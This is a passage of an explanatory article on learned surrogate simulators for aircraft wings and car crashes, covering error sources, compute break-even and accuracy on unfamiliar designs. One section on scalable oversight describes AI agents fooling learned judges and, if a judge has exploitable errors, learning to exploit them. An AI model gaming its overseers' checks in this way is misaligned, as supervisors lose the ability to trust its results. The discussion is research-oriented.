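# Machine-learned surrogate simulators for judging novel engineering designs

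## What surrogate simulators are and what judging a design requires

A surrogate simulator is a fast learned model that predicts the result of a slower simulation or physical test. Engineers train it on past results and then use it on designs that nobody has yet simulated or built. For an aircraft wing, a surrogate can predict drag in about a second, where the conventional calculation takes more than a day of processor-core time. That speed makes surrogates attractive for judging new designs, especially now that AI systems propose designs faster than anyone can test them. How far to trust a surrogate depends on the decision it supports and on how many of the possible differences between its prediction and a working aircraft are included in its published accuracy.

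### One wing, from proposal to flight

An airliner that cruises at transonic speed flies a little below the speed of sound. Air speeds up over the upper surface of its wing, turns supersonic there and then slows abruptly through a shock wave. Small changes in the wing's shape can move or strengthen that shock and so change the drag. *SuperWing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of such wings, describes each one with 38 numbers, which are all that defines a proposed wing at this stage. Of these, 20 fix the airfoil section, and 18 fix the sweep, taper, twist and other features along the span.

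Engineers work out how the wing performs by solving the equations of fluid motion. Solving the full Navier–Stokes equations for a whole wing at flight conditions takes too much computation, so engineers usually solve an averaged version, which replaces the individual turbulent eddies with a turbulence model that approximates their effect. A solver is a conventional program that computes a physical result by solving such equations numerically. For flows of air and water, the field is called computational fluid dynamics, or CFD. The SuperWing solver divides the air around each wing into more than three million cells and iterates until the residual, the amount by which the current solution fails to satisfy the equations, is close to zero. Computing the dataset's 28,856 flow solutions, for 4,239 wings, took a 160-core cluster over four months.

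A surrogate skips all of this. The SuperWing models take the wing's surface, the flight speed and the angle of attack, and return the pressure and friction at each point of the surface. Adding these up gives lift and drag. The network learned to make these predictions only from the solver's past results, and it uses no equation of motion. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents search for better wings, CFD averaged 30.4 core-hours per evaluation, while the surrogate took about a second.

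If the wing still looks good, engineers test a scale model in a wind tunnel. The tunnel doesn't fully reproduce flight, because the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity and grows with size and speed, is usually too low. One set of tunnel tests for the Boeing 777 covered Reynolds numbers of 3 to 16 million, while the aircraft cruises at 40 to 50 million. Flight tests come last. Once an aircraft is in service, its operator may also keep a digital twin, a simulation of that individual aircraft that is updated with measurements from it.

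Fitted approximations have a long history in engineering. In 1951 George Box and K. B. Wilson proposed fitting a second-degree polynomial to the results of planned experiments and using this "response surface" to find better operating conditions. Chemical engineers adopted the method. Kriging was first used in mining to estimate ore grades between boreholes, and statisticians applied it to computer simulations in the 1980s. It passes through the known points and gives an error estimate that grows with distance from them. Both methods work best with few inputs and modest amounts of data. Neural networks can take in a whole shape and return a whole flow field, but they need many more solver runs. The SuperWing dataset has no baseline wing, whereas most earlier wing datasets varied the flight conditions around a few fixed wings or perturbed a single baseline wing, which limits any surrogate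 trained on them to similar wings.

### Three gaps between a prediction and the aircraft

The best SuperWing models predict drag with an average error of about 2.5 drag counts, a count being 0.0001 of the drag coefficient. An older convolutional network managed 14.8. The test was a reasonable one, since Yang and colleagues held back a tenth of the wing shapes entirely, rather than holding back some flight conditions for wings already in the training set. But 2.5 counts is the distance from the surrogate to the solver, and nobody flies a solver. The full error is a sum:

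reality − surrogate = (solver − surrogate) + (exact equations − solver) + (reality − exact equations)

The terms on the right are the surrogate error, the numerical error and the model discrepancy. "Exact equations" means a perfect solution of the equations the engineers chose, including the turbulence model. The three terms add up exactly to the total error because the intermediate quantities cancel. The size of the total error is at most the sum of the sizes of the three terms. *Mesh-clustered Gaussian process emulator for partial differential equation boundary value problems* (2023) uses the same inequality to separate surrogate error from numerical error.

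Errors with opposite signs can cancel, though. Suppose a surrogate predicts 270 counts of drag, the solver gives 273, a perfect solution would give 268 and the aircraft shows 271. The surrogate is within one count of the truth because the errors of 3, −5 and 3 largely cancel, which they may not do on the next wing.

Each term needs its own evidence. Solver runs on designs outside the training set provide evidence about the surrogate error, which is what nearly all published accuracy figures report. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) consider even this evidence insufficient, because a single test score does not show how the error changes with more data or a larger model. The score is also an average over designs that resemble the training examples, so it may not apply to a design unlike them, which is called out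 of distribution. SuperWing includes a small out-of-distribution test on two benchmark wings whose sections change much more from root to tip than those of any wing in the dataset. The surrogate predicted the positions of the shocks roughly correctly but was less accurate about their strength.

Verification addresses numerical error by checking that a program solves the chosen equations correctly. The standard method is to refine the grid and see whether the answer settles. When a method behaves as theory predicts, its error shrinks in proportion to a known power of the cell size, so engineers can extrapolate towards infinitely small cells. When the grid is too coarse, the results can be badly wrong. In *Observations on CFD Verification and Validation from the AIAA Drag Prediction Workshops*, Morrison, Kleb and Vassberg describe simulations of flow through a widening duct that used one code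 and one turbulence model but several numerical schemes. On the coarsest grids, some schemes failed to predict the region of reversed flow, while on the finest grid they all agreed on its length.

The SuperWing team ran such a study on three wings and found that the error tended to grow at higher speeds, probably because of stronger shocks. They then generated the dataset on the medium grid to save time and memory. This was a sensible choice, but it puts the medium grid's error into every training example, and more training will not remove it. In *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training*, Setinek, Paischer and colleagues (2026) show that surrogates reproduce this kind of error. They trained a surrogate on solutions of varying numerical quality, with the quality as an extra input. When they asked for a given quality, the surrogate's error closely followed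 the solver's own error at that level.

Neither kind of evidence shows how large the model discrepancy is. Assessing it requires validation, which means using physical measurements to check that the chosen equations describe reality well enough for the intended use. Machine-learning papers often use "validation" to mean a test on held-out data, but a surrogate can pass every such test without anyone having compared it with a physical measurement. Jakeman and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two meanings.

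Aerodynamicists have learned to be cautious about this gap. In 2001 the first Drag Prediction Workshop of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) collected 38 solutions for the same wing and fuselage from 13 different codes. The solutions spread over 270 drag counts, when industry's goal was ±1. Later workshops reduced the scatter, most clearly in 2012, when all participants worked from a common family of grids. But codes can agree with each other and still be wrong about the real flow, and even the wind-tunnel data needed interpretation. The workshop calculations put the aircraft in free air, without the tunnel or the model's mounting, and mostly treated the flow as turbulent everywhere. Morrison and colleagues point out that a correct calculation should therefore differ from the tunnel result by some offset.

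Today's solvers do much better on familiar designs and conditions. According to *Summary of DLR Results from the Seventh AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop* (2024), from the German aerospace centre, CFD gives acceptable drag differences between similar transonic aircraft near cruise. Absolute values and conditions away from the design point remain hard to predict. AIAA's *CFD Drag Prediction Workshop VII (DPW-7)* (2022) therefore focused on flow that separates from the wing behind a strong shock. SuperWing covers angles of attack up to 12 degrees, well beyond cruise, so the surrogate error may well be the smallest of the three terms for part of its range.

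The terms in this sum are hard to separate in practice. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, uses a similar split, with a separate term for badly chosen parameters, and warns that the split is not unique. If someone tunes a turbulence model to match tunnel data on a coarse grid, the tuned values will absorb some of the grid's error, and no one can later separate the grid error from the parameter error by comparing against the same data.

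### Screening, ranking and accepting

How much of this matters depends on what the surrogate is for. Engineers may use it to screen candidates for an expensive test, to rank them, usually to pick the best, or to accept a design as fit to build. People often say a surrogate "works" without saying which of these uses they mean.

Surrogate errors do the least harm in screening. If a poor wing gets through, it wastes one evaluation, about 30 core-hours in WingBench. This can add up, since 4,009 of the 6,629 CFD requests there returned no score, mostly because the meshing failed or the flow calculation stopped early. The surrogate was trained only on calculations that succeeded, and it often predicted high scores in regions where they failed. If the surrogate rejects a good wing, nobody tests it, so nobody discovers the mistake. The only remedy is to use some of the test budget to evaluate candidates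 that the surrogate scores poorly.

Industry adopted CFD largely to screen designs before wind-tunnel tests. Boeing (2003) reported testing more than 50 wings in wind tunnels for its 767 and expected to test no more than a dozen for the aircraft that became the 787, because CFD would eliminate the weaker designs first. A later chart from Boeing (2009) shows the number of wings tested falling from 77 to 11 over roughly the same period. Surrogates are now taking over this screening role, narrowing the set of designs before the more compute-intensive CFD runs.

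Ranking depends on differences, so an error that all candidates share doesn't affect it. If a solver overstates every wing's drag by 20 counts, the order stays the same. Errors that vary from wing to wing can change the order. A simple model assumes that errors on different wings are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero. Under that assumption, a surrogate with the 2.5-count average error from SuperWing would rank the worse of two wings first about a third of the time if their drag truly differs by 2 counts, and about once in 80 comparisons if it differs by 10. Real errors on similar wings are probably correlated, which would make these mistakes less frequent. Still, a surrogate that easily separates good wings from bad may be close to useless for choosing among the finalists. If the ranking is wrong, the team builds a sound wing that burns more fuel than the one it rejected.

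Acceptance, by contrast, depends on absolute values, so all three gaps count in full, and the design has to meet every requirement in every condition it will encounter. A wing with superb cruise drag is no use if it shakes violently in a fast turn. Wrongly accepting a design can lead to anything from an expensive redesign after a tunnel test to an accident, and wrongly rejecting one can end a good project. Jakeman and colleagues note that validation data are usually scarce and may not represent the conditions of actual use, so agreement with past experiments is not enough on its own. Someone has to decide beforehand how much error is tolerable, then show that the prediction error stays within that limit in the conditions where the product will operate.

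### Why a cheap judge would matter

In many fields, checking an answer is easier than finding one, a difference researchers call the generator–verifier gap. *RLSR* (2025), a paper on training language models with their own judgements as reward, gives the example of a judge that runs code to check a mathematical answer that the generating model had to reach by reasoning alone. It lists physics engines as another aid for the judge. However, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds the gap on factual questions only at certain stages of a model's exposure to the data, and cites other work in which models generate answers better than they verify them.

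Engineering design only partly fits the usual picture, in which solutions are harder to produce than to judge. A computer can generate the 38 numbers that define a candidate wing almost instantly, but judging that wing properly takes core-hours of computation and then months of further evaluation. A good wing is still hard to produce, largely because finding one requires so many of these slow judgements, and they hold up the whole design process.

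*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a useful verifier. Its acceptances must track the truth, checking a candidate must take far less work than generating one, and a generator that tries to fool it must not succeed systematically. A solver tracks the truth fairly well but takes too much computation. A surrogate solves that problem, but it may not track the truth or resist being fooled. Even a mediocre judge has some value when nobody is trying to fool it. In the paper's simulation, picking the best of 4,096 random candidates with a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth gave half the gain of a perfect judge. The paper argues that human raters and learned judges both eventually fail under heavy optimization. It does not discuss engineering surrogates, but they are learned models too, and it would be surprising if imitating physics made them immune.

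This matters for supervising AI systems. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" to mean the problem of giving accurate training feedback to AI models as they become more powerful. Design is a natural place to try it. In WingBench, an AI agent left to organize its own research found wings about as good as those of the strongest conventional optimizers over 32 CFD evaluations, though the agent and the optimizers had different starting information and computing budgets. A human supervisor cannot use a day of core time to simulate every shape such an agent considers. A sound judge that needed little compute would let the supervisor check thousands of proposals without understanding how the agent arrived at them, but if the judge had exploitable errors, the same arrangement would train the agent to find those errors.

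## How surrogates are trained and when they make judging cheaper

Engineers can judge a design in a second with a surrogate only because someone has already run the solver on hundreds or thousands of other designs to train it. Whether the surrogate reduces total computing time depends on how many designs they judge with it, and on how well they could have used the solver in the same computing time.

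### From sampled shapes to a drag figure

Training a surrogate starts with choosing which designs to simulate. Engineers set a range for each design variable and often spread their samples by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into as many equal slices as there are samples and uses each slice once. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, describes a dataset of blended-wing aircraft, whose wings merge smoothly into the body. The dataset's makers varied nine variables, such as sweep angles and chord lengths, to produce 999 shapes. They ran a solver on each shape at about nine flight conditions, and it converged in 8,830 cases. To limit the number of variables, the makers kept the airfoil sections fixed, so a surrogate trained on these runs has no examples of the effect of changing them.

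The shape must then be represented as numbers. The design variables are enough if every future design uses the same ones, but a description of the surface is more general. The blended-wing surrogate takes the position of a surface point and the direction the surface faces there, together with the nine variables and the flight condition, and returns the pressure and friction at that point. For crashes, the input must also describe the structure. In the bumper-beam model of *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), the input for each mesh node includes three coordinates and two sheet thicknesses. For each node, the network returns three components of displacement at each of 101 time steps, or 303 numbers in total.

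Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the difference between its output and the solver's. The result is a network that predicts a field, whereas engineers judge designs on a few numbers. For drag, the last step is a sum over small patches of the surface:

drag ≈ Σ (−p **n** + **τ**) · **d** A

Here p is the pressure on a patch, **n** the outward direction, **τ** the friction per unit area, **d** the direction of the oncoming flow and A the patch's area. Pressure on forward-facing surfaces pushes a wing back, pressure on rearward-facing surfaces pushes it forward, and the two largely cancel. A pressure field that looks almost perfect can therefore still give a poor drag figure, although random errors on different patches tend to average out. Errors in peak stress don't average out in this way, because the peak is a maximum over the whole structure.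 One bad prediction at one weld can change the judgment of the design, and a network that smooths the stress field will understate the peak.

### How networks handle a mesh

A solver's mesh may have a million nodes, and the motion of one node can depend on another at the far end of the structure. The main surrogate architectures differ in how they pass information between distant nodes.

A graph network follows the mesh itself. For each edge, a small learned network φ computes a message from the states of the two nodes it joins. Each node then adds up its incoming messages, and a second network ψ updates its state:

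m_ij = φ(h_i, h_j, e_ij), then h_i ← h_i + ψ(h_i, Σ_j m_ij)

The state of node i is h_i, and e_ij describes the edge, such as its length and direction. The same φ and ψ apply everywhere, which suits irregular shapes and local effects. But a message travels only one edge per round, so it travels 15 edges in 15 rounds, on a mesh that may be hundreds of edges across. In a crash, a crumpling panel can also hit a part with which it shares no edge, so the model needs extra edges between surfaces that come close to each other.

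Neural operators learn a map from one function to another, such as from the permeability of the ground at every point to the water pressure at every point, so they depend less on any one grid. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) uses a version of the Fourier neural operator. Each layer splits the current field into waves, keeps those up to a chosen frequency, multiplies each by a learned matrix and adds the results back together. This lets every point influence every other point within a single layer. The discarded short waves carry fine detail, so Huang and Stuart add a separate local term to each layer.

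Attention models compare every item with every other, which would mean a trillion pairs for a mesh of a million nodes. Transolver, the architecture behind ShapeBench's combat-aircraft surrogate, avoids this by learning to compress the nodes into a small number of "slices". It exchanges information among the slices and maps the result back to the nodes, so computation grows only in proportion to the size of the mesh. AB-UPT, which the Austrian company Emmi AI presented in June 2025, computes attention among a limited set of anchor points and uses them to predict the value at any other point. Emmi AI reported scaling it to more than 100 million mesh cells. Researchers have also begun to combine the families of models. *BAT-NO* (2026), a paper on crash prediction for vehicle components, describes a hybrid that passes messages between neighbours and uses attention for longer distances.

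### Adding the equations to the training objective

The plain training objective is the average squared difference from the solver's fields. A physics-informed loss adds a penalty for violating the governing equations. For a network f with weights θ, a simple version is:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i ‖f_θ(x_i) − y_i‖² + λ (1/M) Σ_j R_θ(x′_j, z_j)²

The first sum runs over N simulated cases, where x_i is the design with its flight condition and y_i is the solver's field. The second runs over M pairs of a design x′_j and a point z_j in the flow, and R_θ is the residual of the predicted flow at that point. The number λ weights the penalty. In water, for example, conservation of mass requires ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y + ∂w/∂z = 0, where u, v and w are the components of velocity, and the residual is the value of the left side for the predicted flow. Software can differentiate the network directly, so the penalty needs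 no solver run and can use designs x′_j that nobody has simulated.

If engineers drop the first sum and add terms for the boundary and starting conditions, they have a physics-informed neural network, or PINN, which needs no solver data. But *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) describes PINNs as orders of magnitude slower than standard methods at solving equations, and as often failing to converge even on toy problems. PINNs have had some success at inverse problems, such as inferring an equation's unknown parameters from data, but that is a different task from judging a design.

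The penalty also requires a flow field to differentiate. The SuperWing surrogates' surface predictions aren't enough to compute a Navier–Stokes residual, because the equations describe the air around the wing.

### Mistral's crash model

Surrogates are now growing as language models did. In December 2026 the French company Mistral AI announced a crash model called Crashtral. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Crash Dynamics (Crashtral)*, the largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 40,000 full-vehicle crash simulations covering eight vehicles. Crashtral predicts a crash in seconds, while each full-vehicle simulation in industry takes hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed models.

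Crashtral groups neighbouring mesh elements into patches and represents each patch, each part and each weld or joint as one token, the unit that a transformer processes. Patch and part tokens attend to one another across the whole vehicle, while weld and joint tokens exchange information with the patches that the welds and joints hold together. Decoders then turn the tokens back into the displacement of every node and the stress and strain of every element. *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that each patch contains at most 128 elements. This reduces about a million elements to about 10,000 tokens, and the number of possible pairs from about a trillion to about a hundred million. The model also takes the time since impact as an input, so it can predict any moment of the crash in one pass and avoid the errors that build up when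 a model steps forward from its own previous predictions.

The training set took a lot of computation to produce and covers only one type of crash. Razzaq reports about 12 million core-hours for 55,049 simulations, or roughly 218 per run, from which Mistral drew the 40,000. Every run is a head-on impact into a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h. Faisal (2026) notes in *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* that the model has no examples of side or rear collisions, which Mistral plans to add in later versions.

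Within that scope the results are good. On one pickup truck, the largest model's average displacement error was 7.1 mm, against 8.5 mm for the best competing architecture. On 128 held-out crashes, it predicted the occupant load criterion, a measure of the load the car's deceleration would put on a belted occupant, with an average error of 0.56 g. A model trained on all eight vehicles outperformed models trained on one vehicle each. Errors were much larger on a vehicle outside the training set until Mistral fine-tuned the model on simulations of that vehicle.

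Mistral presents Crashtral as a screening tool. Neil Ashton, its vice president of computational engineering, says in Dotson's *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering* (2026) that engineers could use the model to narrow down designs and so run fewer long simulations before building a prototype. Physical tests remain the final reference. Ashton's colleague Johannes Brandstetter thinks car development could shrink from three years to two. That is the seller's own estimate for a model still in preview, and achieving it would also depend on much outside the crash department.

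BMW and Mistral announced a project in May 2026 that starts with BMW's existing data. Fischer, in *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*, describes an archive of more than a petabyte, to which BMW adds thousands of virtual crashes every week. The partners want to train specialized models on it. Crashtral's training data came from public vehicle models, so its published accuracy is no evidence of how accurate models trained on BMW's archive will be. The archive still affects the economics, because BMW ran those simulations for other reasons and has already paid for them.

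### Where the break-even point lies

Huang and Stuart write the lifetime cost of each approach as a simple sum. Judging N_q designs with the solver costs N_q × C_solver. Judging them with a surrogate costs C_data + C_train + N_q × C_infer, for the training simulations, the training itself and the predictions. The two are equal when

N_q = (C_data + C_train) / (C_solver − C_infer)

If the same solver produced the N training examples, then C_data is N × C_solver, so the break-even number is always somewhat more than N. A surrogate built from scratch has to judge more designs than it trained on before it saves anything.

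ShapeBench includes a surrogate for a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, whose shape depends on 16 variables. Fazliani and colleagues trained it on 3,570 simulations and put one simulation at about 1.13 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. The training data thus come to roughly 4,000 GPU-hours. One new design takes 1.13 GPU-hours to simulate directly, or 1.2 seconds on an ordinary processor with the surrogate. If each design needs one simulation, the totals are:

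| Designs judged | Solver alone | Surrogate, including its training data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 113 GPU-hours | 4,034 GPU-hours |
| 3,570 | 4,034 GPU-hours | 4,034 GPU-hours and 1 CPU-hour |
| 100,000 | 113,000 GPU-hours | 4,034 GPU-hours and 34 CPU-hours |

These figures exclude the compute used to train the network, which raises the break-even point. Checking the results raises it further, because simulating the surrogate's 100 best designs takes another 113 GPU-hours, and engineers have to judge about 100 more designs with the surrogate to offset that.

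The table still overstates the surrogate's advantage, because it assumes that engineers would otherwise simulate every candidate, when a competent engineer would simulate only some of them. The WingBench searches found good wings with 32 CFD evaluations. A search of that size on the combat aircraft would take about 36 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the computing time needed to generate the training data. Some solvers also support adjoint methods, which compute how drag responds to all the design variables at once, in a time that hardly depends on the number of variables. For one aircraft with one mission, building a surrogate from scratch is probably a waste of computing time. It becomes worthwhile when engineers repeatedly search the same family of shapes for different missions or constraints, or when AI agents produce thousands of proposals that each need evaluating.

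A surrogate may have to be used on a very large number of designs before it saves as much computing time as its training data took to produce. NeuralFoil, a surrogate for two-dimensional airfoils, replaces a program that takes about half a second per run, and its developer trained it on tens of millions of those runs. It would have to be used tens of millions of times to make up for them, which is realistic only for a tool that many people share.

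Problems that need little computation may have no break-even point, because the solver is faster than the network. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026) timed both on the same type of GPU. For Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, on a 160 × 160 grid, the solver took 0.2 milliseconds to compute one frame and the surrogate took 7. But the surrogate was three times as fast on a three-dimensional flow where the solver had to take 20 small steps per frame on a fine grid.

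### How much earlier speed claims were worth

These calculations all depend on how long the solver is assumed to take, and researchers long chose figures that favored the surrogate. McGreivy and Hakim searched for every paper that both used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, but 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

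McGreivy and Hakim counted a baseline as weak if it broke either of two rules. The first is that the surrogate and the standard method must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, since a standard solver can also run faster on a coarser grid. Timing a rough surrogate against the very accurate solver that produced its training data breaks this rule. The second is that the standard method must be efficient for the problem. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven. For the most cited paper in the review, which introduced the Fourier neural operator, the surrogate's speedup fell from a thousand times to seven times. Another well-known surrogate went from 24 times faster than the standard method to 10 times slower. Only four of the 82 papers reported that their surrogate did worse than a standard method,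 which suggests that many negative results were never published.

The 2024 review's replications dealt mostly with one- and two-dimensional equations on simple regions, where specialists have spent decades making solvers fast. A surrogate has much more room to improve on the solver's speed in a crash simulation or a three-dimensional wing, so the 79% figure doesn't estimate how many industrial claims are wrong. It is still a good reason to ask which solver a claimed speedup was measured against, and at what accuracy.

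The review *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) still uses the finding as its main example of exaggerated claims, and adds that a network built for one equation and one geometry should not be compared uncritically with a general-purpose solver library. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) presents its method as a direct response to McGreivy and Hakim. It timed a complete simulation, using the production solver at the same fidelity as the baseline, and the surrogate failed to speed it up. One reason is that the parts of a simulation the network doesn't replace still take as long as before. If a network replaces a component that takes a fifth of the running time, the whole simulation can become at most 1.25 times as fast, even if the network takes no time.

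In a follow-up benchmark, Huang and Stuart compared neural operators with suitable solvers on underground flow, two-dimensional fluid motion and the pressure on three-dimensional vehicles. They excluded the resources needed to produce data and train the networks. At low to moderate accuracy, the surrogates were substantially faster on all three problems. At high accuracy, the solvers were more efficient on all three, and more data or larger networks brought smaller and smaller improvements. Surrogates therefore have an advantage in screening designs, but choosing between close finalists or accepting a design usually requires the accuracy at which solvers are more efficient.

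### Missing training data

A surrogate saves computing time in judging new designs only when there are many candidates, and it needs a workable solver to produce its training data. A physics-informed loss doesn't get around the need for a solver, because it requires the governing equations in usable form, and engineers who have those can usually write a solver. There are exceptions to these limits, though they are narrower than they first appear.

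The case for a surrogate is strongest when someone else has already paid for the training data, as with BMW's archive or a pretrained model. Faisal reports that the pretrained model Crashtral needed 44 simulations to adapt to an unfamiliar truck, while a model trained on that truck alone needed 108. At the average cost of Mistral's own runs, that is about 9,600 core-hours instead of 23,500. Mistral plans to release the weights in January 2027, and a carmaker that downloads them would pay only for the adaptation. It would then break even after dozens of designs, which a single vehicle programme easily exceeds. Mistral also reports that adapting the model to a mesh finer than any in its original training set took one-eighteenth of the data needed to train from scratch. For established kinds of product with large archives, this largely removes the cost of training data. It helps much less with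 a new kind of vehicle, since neither the archive nor the pretrained model has examples of one.

Surrogates can also be pretrained on data that takes less computation to produce than full physics simulations. GeoPT, a model that MIT News covered in August 2026, learns from synthetic motion data before training on any solver output. *SimpFlow* (2026) pretrains on simplified fluid physics and tests whether that helps with car crashes. With 20 crash simulations for training, pretraining cut the error from 55% to 48%. With 40 and 60 simulations, the pretrained model did worse than one trained from scratch, and with 80 both had an error of about 12%. In the same test, GeoPT stayed close to the model trained from scratch throughout. These figures come from a single random seed, so the differences may be partly noise. Still, an error of 48% is useless for judging a car body, and adding 60 simulations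 reduced the error far more than any pretraining did.

When a solver takes too long to run thousands of times, engineers can train a network to correct the results of a faster method. VortexNet, another of the ShapeBench surrogates, starts from the pressures given by a vortex-lattice calculation, which treats a wing as a thin sheet and ignores viscosity, and learns the correction that brings them close to full CFD. The network has less to learn because the faster method already captures the broad pattern. The training data still required 600 simulations, covering 15 delta wings at 40 flow conditions each, or about 270,000 core-hours at ShapeBench's figure of 450 core-hours per run. The wings varied only in sweep angle and airfoil section. If a solver needs too much computing time to run even a few dozen times, there is hardly any data from which to learn a correction.

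Surrogates can also be trained on experiments, which need no solver. Box and Wilson's response surfaces were trained this way. Such surrogates have an advantage in accuracy because measurements contain measurement error but not a solver's numerical error or model discrepancy. The best-known modern example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, which learned mainly from structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory and deposited in a public archive since the 1970s. Few engineering fields have a comparable archive. Toyota reported in 2010 that it ran more than 1,600 physical crash tests a year, each costing about $30,000 and taking 11 working days to plan and carry out. At that rate, a dataset as large as the one for the combat aircraft would take over two years and cost about $107 million, and each test would destroy a vehicle. Learning from experiments works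 where tests are small and quick, as with chemical processes or material samples. For whole cars and aircraft, engineers will have to keep getting most of their training data from solvers.

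## How accuracy changes on designs unlike the training data

How far a surrogate's accuracy falls on an unfamiliar design depends on what is new about the design. Surrogates sometimes stay accurate when a parameter value is a little outside the training range. They usually fail on an unfamiliar family of shapes until engineers supply some simulations of it. They have no basis for predicting the effects of a physical mechanism missing from the training data.

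### Three kinds of novelty

A design may be new only because a familiar parameter has a value outside the training range, such as a wing swept by 50 degrees when the training wings were swept by at most 40. The same parameters still describe the wing, and the surrogate has to extrapolate from the trend in its training data.

A new shape family is one that no setting of the old parameters can produce. For example, changing a sedan's wheelbase and windshield angle never turns it into a pickup truck. A surrogate that takes only those parameters as input can't represent such a shape, while one that takes the surface as input can, but has to predict the effects of features missing from its training data.

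A new physical mechanism is the hardest case, and a slender column shows why. Under a light load, a column shortens in proportion to the load. Above a critical load it buckles, bowing out sideways. If its ends can pivot, that load is

P_cr = π² E I / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, L the length and I a measure of how well the cross-section resists bending. For a steel rod one metre long and 10 mm thick, this comes to about 970 newtons. Suppose a surrogate learns from loads of up to 900 newtons. Its training data lie on a straight line, so it will probably predict that 1,100 newtons shortens the rod by 0.07 mm. In fact the rod buckles. The new load is only 22% above the training range, and ten thousand more simulations below 900 newtons would just confirm the straight line. The solver can be wrong in the same way, because the simplest kind of structural analysis gives that straight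 line at any load.

Stall and combustion instability can also introduce mechanisms that are missing from the training data. As a wing's angle of attack increases, lift rises steadily until the air separates from the upper surface, and then lift drops. Raising the angle beyond the training range may therefore change only a parameter value at first, but introduce a new mechanism a few degrees later. In a gas turbine or rocket engine, pressure waves can disturb the flame, and the uneven burning can strengthen the waves. A surrogate trained on steady simulations can't predict these oscillations because its training data contains none.

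### Measuring distance from the training data

When a design has only a few variables, engineers can check whether each value lies within its range in the training data. They can also check whether the combination of values lies inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points.

Comparing whole shapes requires a different measure. PhysicsX's *Scaling Physics AI for Automotive Aerodynamics* (2026), a post by a company that sells engineering surrogates, uses the chamfer distance, which is the average distance from each point on one surface to the nearest point on the other once the two shapes are aligned. It reflects differences in overall form but not how much they matter aerodynamically. A slightly sharper edge at the back of a car can change where the airflow separates while barely changing the chamfer distance.

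A third option is to measure distance inside the surrogate. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator*, Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026) do this for cars. Their network's encoder compresses each car into a list of numbers. For a new car, they compute the distance from its list to that of the nearest training car, the average distance to the nearest five, and the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists. They set the thresholds by treating each training car in turn as new and measuring how far it is from the others. A car that fails at least two of the three tests counts as out of distribution. A sedan from a familiar family was 35.1 units from its nearest neighbour, while one from an unfamiliar family was 49.2 units away and failed all three tests.

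For candidates that come up during a search, the team uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d(**h**) = √[(**h** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**h** − **μ**)]

Here **μ** is the average of the training cars' lists and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training cars hardly vary. Fan and colleagues send a candidate to the solver if it lies further out than 60% of the training cars. This threshold is cautious, since 40% of the training cars would exceed it. But a single average and covariance describe one cluster, and these training cars form three. A shape in the empty space between the clusters could lie close to the average and not be sent to the solver.

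All these measures can mislead because they compare designs and not physics. The rod at 1,100 newtons, for example, is close to its training data by any reasonable measure. An encoder may also ignore a feature that never varied in training, so two cars that differ only in that feature could get the same encoding. A small distance is therefore only weak evidence that a prediction is right, although a large one is still a good reason to doubt it.

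### Why a random split overstates reliability

The usual way to test a surrogate is to set aside a random tenth or fifth of the simulations. Public car datasets contain thousands of shapes, but software produces them by stretching and bending a few base cars. By PhysicsX's count, the 8,121 shapes in the popular DrivAerNet++ dataset come from three base cars, and the 1,994 in SHIFT-SUV come from two.

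Suppose a dataset has 100 variants of each car and the developers hold back a tenth at random for testing. Each test shape then has about 90 variants of the same car in the training set. The test measures how well the surrogate interpolates between variants of a known car, but gives almost no evidence of how well it will predict a new one. PhysicsX compared the training and test shapes in DrivAerNet++ and found that even the least similar pair had nearly the same proportions, differing mainly in details such as hood slope and windshield angle.

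Accuracy on unfamiliar designs can be tested by holding back whole families of designs from training. For this purpose, DrivAerNet++ has only three independent examples among its 8,121 designs. PhysicsX has a commercial interest in this argument because it has built a more varied dataset, but the argument follows from how the public datasets were made.

A random split is still the right test for a team that will only adjust cars already in its database, but the result isn't evidence about how accurate the surrogate will be on a new car. SuperWing's test falls between these two cases. It held back whole wings, so the shapes were new, but their parameters came from the same ranges as those of the training wings.

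### New values of familiar parameters

The most encouraging results come from AB-UPT, Emmi AI's attention model. In *Going with the Speed of Sound* (2025), Paischer, Cotteleer and colleagues, most of them at Emmi AI, describe 29,727 simulations of wings at subsonic and transonic speeds. All the wings have the same airfoil section. The team varied span, taper, sweep, the chord at the root, flight speed and angle of attack, and held back the 1,000 outermost combinations as an out-of-distribution test. They report accuracy as

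R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

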